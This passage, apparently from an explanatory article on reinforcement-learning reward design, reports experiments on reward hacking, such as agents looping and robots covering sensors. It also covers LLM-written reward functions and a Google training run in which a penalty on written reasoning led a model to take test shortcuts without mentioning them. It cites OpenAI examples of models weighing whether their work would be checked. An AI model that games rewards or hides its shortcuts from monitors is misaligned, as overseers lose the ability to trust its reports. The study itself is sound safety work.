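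The table shows true returns, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five runs with the best penalty weight.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with KL penalty on actions | Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | -2,280 | -57,380 | -1,330 | -1,150 | -930 |
| Pandemic restrictions | -12.3 | -29.6 | -12.2 | -11.2 | -2.7 |
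| Glucose control | -72,600 | -599,000 | -73,400 | -47,600 | -43,400 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Optimising the proxy alone led to reward hacking in all five tasks. The χ² penalty prevented it, although in the pandemic task the agent still missed most of the possible improvement. For the language model, the difference between the penalties was smaller than the variation between runs. The tomato task resembles the cleaning robot example, because the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

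The best penalty weight in these experiments is the one that gave the highest true return, but a designer usually can't measure true return. The theory suggests a weight based on r, but calculating r also requires the true reward, at least for the base policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the χ² penalty on states and actions worked over a wider range of weights than penalties on action probabilities, so an imprecise estimate may be enough.

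A proxy can also be hackable when its correlation with the true reward is perfect. If the base policy always cleans and never touches the sensor, the sensor is always right, so r = 1 and the suggested penalty weight is zero. The theorem doesn't apply to a policy that covers the sensor, because it holds only for policies that do nothing the base policy never does. A designer would therefore have to enforce that limit separately.

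Learned reward models have a similar weakness. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain that as a language model trains, its answers move further from the reward model's training examples, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

### Four returns to compare before training

A designer can catch many of these faults without training an agent, by calculating whether the intended behaviour earns a higher return than ending the episode as soon as possible, doing nothing, or repeating a loop.

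The table shows this check applied to the cleaning robot, with no discounting. The robot loops by tipping its dust back onto the floor before the room is clean and starting again.

| Reward | Cover the sensor | Stand still | Loop | Clean the room | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 per step | -3 | falls without limit | falls without limit | -20 | covering |
| -1 per step of activity, 0 for standing still | -3 | 0 | falls without limit | -20 | standing still |
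| +1 per patch cleaned | 0 | 0 | grows without limit | +20 | looping |
| -1 per step and -30 for covering the sensor | -33 | falls without limit | falls without limit | -20 | cleaning |

The last reward needs a second device, such as a camera, to detect a covered sensor. Any penalty above 17 would be enough. The designer should use the discount factor and time limit planned for training, since both can change the ranking. The check covers only the behaviours on the list, so if the robot could also cover the camera, the designer has to add that behaviour to the list.

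*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for the rewards of self-driving cars. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the others is a warning. One of the first four checks that when people agree one drive is better than another, the better drive has the higher return. The four-return comparison is a small version of this check, applied to the behaviours that penalties most often favour by mistake.

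A designer can also calculate how much crash risk the reward makes worthwhile. Suppose a completed trip has a return of -10, staying parked has -50 and a crash has -1,000. Driving then has a higher expected return than staying parked as long as the chance of a crash is below about 4%, or one trip in 25. To lower that threshold to one crash in a million trips, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty to about 40 million.

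Knox and colleagues also treat unsafe shaping as a fault. They advise designers to define the true reward separately from any shaping reward, and then to use a safe form of shaping or none. They warn against adjusting a reward by trial and error until the agent performs well. They say designers should use what they observe only to measure the task's outcomes better or to tune a separate shaping reward.

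In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth and colleagues showed experimentally that a designer who tunes a reward by trial and error can overfit it to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works less well with others. The cyber-defence experiments had a related problem, because shifts in the reward seemed to matter a great deal until Bates and colleagues changed how their program clipped gradients. Booth and colleagues also watched experts design rewards and found that they tended to judge each state and action on its own, although the agent learns from the total reward. A small bonus for a useful action can look harmless when judged this way, even if the agent's best policy is then to collect the bonus in a loop.

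### Rewards written by a language model

Language models also write rewards that an agent can collect without reaching the goal. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions as short Python programs, then used them to train PPO agents. In DoorKey, the grid task with a key and a locked door, one of these functions gave +0.02 for every step forward. Fifty steps therefore earned 1, the most the task itself gives for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes.

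To repair such rewards, the researchers first trained an agent for 500 episodes and measured its average reward and success rate. Their program then looked for two patterns:

- an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%, which suggests that the agent is collecting bonuses without finishing;
- an average reward below 0.1 with a success rate below 10%, which suggests that the bonuses are too small to guide it.

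The language model received its earlier code, the measurements and any warning, then wrote a new version. It could revise the code up to three times before the full training run. The table shows average success rates from ten runs on four of the tasks.

| Task | No shaping | First version | After repair | Reward written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
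| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Repair helped most in tasks with clear intermediate goals, such as picking up a key. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better without shaping.

The warnings may not explain the improvement, because the repair prompt also contained a general list of common faults. When Wang and colleagues removed both the list and the warnings, success fell to 68.6% in DoorKey and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. With the list but no warnings, success was 87.6% and 70.7%. In a stricter test, three language models received the full instructions and the list of faults before writing their first version. Repair then raised the average in five of six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

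The first warning can also be wrong. In Hopper, the simulated hopping robot, success isn't defined for an episode, so the program recorded a success rate of zero while the average reward was about 2,000. It therefore warned of reward hacking every time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. Agents trained this way averaged 525 on the standard reward, compared with 882 for agents trained on that reward alone for the same total number of episodes. Comparing the return of the learned behaviour with that of the intended behaviour would avoid this mistake, because the comparison doesn't depend on a fixed threshold.

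### Penalising the visible signs of a shortcut

If a designer can't detect a shortcut directly, penalising a visible sign of it may seem a reasonable substitute. Suppose a language model has a 40% chance of passing a set of tests honestly, but can always pass by a shortcut. Passing earns 1, and a grader subtracts 0.8 if the model's written reasoning mentions the shortcut. The expected returns are

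honest attempt: 0.4

shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning: 0.2

shortcut, not mentioned: 1

The penalty makes the open shortcut worse than honest work, but the best policy is now to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

Google observed this pattern in one of its training runs, where it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2%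 to 36.4%.

The 61% fall is in the number of words, not the number of shortcuts. If the features of the solutions are a fair measure of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer monitoring only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

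In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the model stopped mentioning shortcuts because of the penalty. The reward for passing could by itself explain the additional shortcuts, so the comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused them. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

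Newer models may take fewer shortcuts. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Tests for cheating must examine the solutions as well as the reasoning, or they will miss models that have learned to cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning.

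### Does a trained policy seek reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that a trained policy need not seek reward at all, whereas this account has so far treated high return as the agent's aim. Reward determines how training changes the policy's parameters. In REINFORCE, for example, the return scales each update, but the policy network may never receive the reward as an input. Training could produce a robot that heads for dirty patches because doing so was rewarded during training, without the robot representing reward. The argument is weaker for Q-learning, where the agent explicitly estimates returns and picks the action with the highest estimate.

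Turner's point is supported by experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the policy learns to pursue something that coincided with it during training. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.

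In 2022, Shah and colleagues found the same kind of error with negative rewards. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its rewards, which would have given a reward-seeking agent a reason to stop.

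Training on reward shapes a policy's behaviour whether or not the policy represents reward. Suppose a cleaning robot accidentally covers its sensor in 1% of episodes, for a return of -3, and cleans the room in the rest, for a return of -20. Its average return is -19.83, so an episode in which it covers the sensor has an advantage of +16.83. With a softmax over the two behaviours and a step size of 0.1, one such episode raises the probability of covering from 1% to about 22%. Learning also depends on which behaviours the policy happens to try. If the robot never covers its sensor during training, no update reinforces covering, even though covering has the highest return.

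OpenAI has published examples of language models reasoning about how people will check their work. In one, a model was told not to use code for intermediate calculations. It considered that there might be "no penalty for using code" if nobody could tell, then concluded that its code would be visible and decided to comply. In another, a model given an impossible coding task considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer. If answers that follow such reasoning earn more reward on average, training will reinforce the reasoning too, though these examples don't show that the models value reward for its own sake.
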